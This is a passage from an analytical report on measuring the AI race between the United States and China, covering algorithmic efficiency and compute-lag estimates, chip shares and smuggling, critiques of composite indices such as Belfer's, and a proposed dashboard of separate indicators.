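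Progress at the frontier can also change speed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and R1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale. This makes long-run trends easier to follow because models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

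Research, talent and benchmark trends all signalled China's progress, but model counts did not and computing power would not have. The narrower measures therefore have a better record than the composite scores, but that record covers only one country and one event. With five measures, some were likely to match the outcome by chance.

### Turning computing power into months

A fivefold gap in computing power sounds enormous. How far behind it leaves a country depends on how quickly others learn to do the same work with fewer chips. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls by a factor *f* each year, and a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, the follower's lag in years is

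$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln f}$$

This assumes that both countries put the same share of their chips into their best model and that new methods reach the follower immediately. Estimates of *f* vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from an American AI safety institute, gives 3 as the standard figure, based on data from 2012 to 2023. For 2023 to 2025 it estimates 16 to 60, by fitting a line to the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power at the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates an efficiency gain of about sixfold.

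| Yearly fall in computing power needed (own calculation) | Lag with a fifth of the leader's computing power |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months |

R1 was about four months behind on Raschka's measure, and CAISI put later Chinese models six to eight months behind, so the faster rates predict roughly the right lag. But a forecaster in December 2024 would probably have used the standard figure and predicted a lag of a year and a half, because the faster rates were not published until eleven months after R1. They also rest on outsiders' guesses about training runs, and Anthropic has since said that such guesses were too high for its own models.

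On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said computing power tracks the frontier less accurately than outsiders expect.

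Many companies could carry out a run of that size. Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a theoretical speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it would finish 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about two million, ten times as many as Colossus (own calculations). A country with a small share of the world's computing power can still have far more than it needs to train one such model.

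Part of the gain in capability comes after initial training, the most expensive stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training. But their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, and Kaplan uses this rise to show what reinforcement learning can add. DeepSeek used a similar approach to turn its V3 model into R1.

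In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. These models matter most for a measure of the frontier. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its figures may not be typical.

### Why chips still matter

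Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, with *L* for research labour and *C* for the computing power available for experiments:

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

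By this formula, a country with equally good researchers and a fifth of the computing power would improve its algorithms about 48% as fast (own calculation). The exponents are assumptions, but the result shows why the earlier estimates of the lag may be too optimistic for China, since they assume a follower can copy every new method immediately. If American laboratories managed to keep their methods secret, China would have to find its own at about half the speed, and the lag would grow each year.

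Some methods also favour whoever has more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves almost no compute in a small training run but cuts the compute needed for a large one to a quarter. A laboratory limited to small runs might test such a method and reject it.

National shares of computing power are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and many users rent machines in another country. Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled into China, which would put the country's share of the world's stock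 at the end of 2025 between 9% and 17% (own calculation, using Stanford HAI's world total).

### Composite scores built for rivalry

Several newer composite scores set out to measure power rather than vibrancy or readiness. The best documented is from Harvard's Belfer Center. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, rank 25 countries in five technologies. AI makes up 25% of the overall score and has eight pillars:

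| Pillar | Weight in the AI score | Main indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable models |
| Computing power | 15% | Number of supercomputers on the Top500 list |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband connections |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Win rates on a Stanford benchmark |
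| Global player | 2.5% | Role in AI summits and international pledges |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI laws passed, 2016 to 2023 |

These weights suit a forecast of frontier capability much better than Stanford's do. Measures of models make up 25% of the score, compared with about 5% of Stanford's, and one of them covers model quality. Policy and diplomacy together make up only 5%.

The indicators are less of an improvement than the weights. Broadband connections are a poor measure of the text and code a country's laboratories can train on. The Top500 list still stands in for AI chips, and papers stand in for talent. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of these two proxies and add that breakthroughs increasingly happen in companies. They also tried to correct for Chinese state money by adding $2.16 billion from government guidance funds for 2023. Fudan University's summary puts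 the funds' total investment in AI at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year (own calculation), so the correction may be too small.

Rosenbach and colleagues estimate missing country data from variables such as GDP, GDP per head and population. This is more sensible than Stanford's use of the median, but it makes the score more similar to the baseline it needs to outperform. They also cite evidence that GDP and GDP per head together predicted the outcomes of great-power conflicts better than the Composite Index of National Capability, an older score based on population, industry and armed forces. They use this to defend the close link between their indicators and income, but it is also an example of a simpler measure predicting better than a composite score.

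The Belfer index came out in June 2025, five months after R1, but its data are mostly from 2023. It says that R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 showed the American lead to be more vulnerable than people had assumed, yet its scores give the United States a wide lead, with China and Europe roughly tied for second. That tie has not predicted model quality well. Mistral's best model is now far behind China's best, so Europe keeps pace with China only if Google DeepMind's models count as British.

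The index accounts for chips better. Semiconductors make up 35% of the overall score, more than any other technology, and Taiwan ranks seventh, compared with 16th in the Observer's ranking. But the index still averages its pillars, and the Netherlands, despite its dominance in lithography machines, ranks only 14th, four places below Russia (own count).

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, October 2025) scores only the United States, China and China's regions. It gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4.

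| Dimension | Weight | United States | China | American lead (own subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 9.98 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.03 | 8.72 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.15 | 6.91 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
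| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

The gap of 8.7 points looks closer to the small differences between the countries' models than Stanford's gap of 41.65 does. But policy, which has only a tenth of the weight, adds more to the American lead than technical performance does. Without policy, the gap would be about 5.7 points (own calculation, with the other weights scaled up). The policy dimension draws partly on Oxford Insights' readiness index, so this composite score contains part of another.

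Li and Yin fix one fault of the older indices. They scale each indicator between fixed upper and lower limits instead of between the highest and lowest countries' values, so American growth doesn't automatically lower China's score. But they don't list the limits, and different limits would change the gap between the two countries. They also concede that the index doesn't fully capture the surge in foundation models in 2024.

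A policy change can even reverse the order of the top two countries. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) moved China ahead of the United States mainly because Washington had repealed an executive order on AI safety. That is reasonable in a governance index, but it has nothing to do with capability. All 40 countries in the index have a national AI strategy, so having one no longer distinguishes them. The Tech Scorecard from SCSP, an American think tank focused on competition with China, likewise includes a category for how well governments use strategy, regulation and alliances.

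Hindsight is a problem for all of these measures. Their makers chose indicators and weights after seeing R1, and almost certainly had it in mind. A narrow gap in an October 2025 index is therefore no evidence that the same method would have found a narrow gap in 2023.

### A dashboard in place of one score

The *AI Competitiveness Framework* from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, starts with a question rather than a ranking. Analysts first focus the assessment, then identify what drives success and which signals to watch, and only then analyse data. The dashboard below follows the same order and reports seven measures without combining them into a total.

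| Measure | What a change would warn of | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Months between each country's best model and the leader, on private tests and in user votes | A country catching up or falling back | Monthly, and after each major release |
| AI chips in each country and under its companies' control | A shift in who can run experiments and serve users | Quarterly |
| Computing power needed to match last year's best model | Followers catching up with few chips | Every six months |
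| Where top researchers trained and where they work | New laboratories several years ahead | Yearly |
| Exposure to a cut in chip supply | A sudden loss of computing power | Yearly, and after each new export rule |
| Hacking ability of the best open-weight model | Stronger attacks from low-ranked countries | After each major release |
| Share of people and firms using AI, and whose models they use | Economic gains and dependence on suppliers | Quarterly |

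Chip data needs frequent updates because sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, a year-old table would miss 60% of all the computing power ever sold (own calculation). Data on researchers changes more slowly but is still worth checking every year. Fudan University's summary reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

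Most of the data already exist. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. It also finds that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. The third row is the hardest to fill because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

The dashboard's rows will often show different gaps between countries. In late 2026, the United States had about seven times China's share of new chips, but its models were only months ahead. An average would hide that difference, which is the most useful information on the dashboard. A government worried about the next model release should look at the lag between countries' models, and one planning for a war over Taiwan should look at exposure to a cut in chip supply. Every row also needs a fixed rule for assigning nationality,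 because Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom.

This dashboard has the same weakness as the Belfer index, since its rows reflect what mattered between 2023 and 2026. It can only be tested on later events, and only if its users write down beforehand what would count as a warning. For example, a warning might be that a country's best model stays within three months of the leader on private tests for two quarters in a row. If a country built the world's best model without first triggering that warning, the dashboard would have failed.
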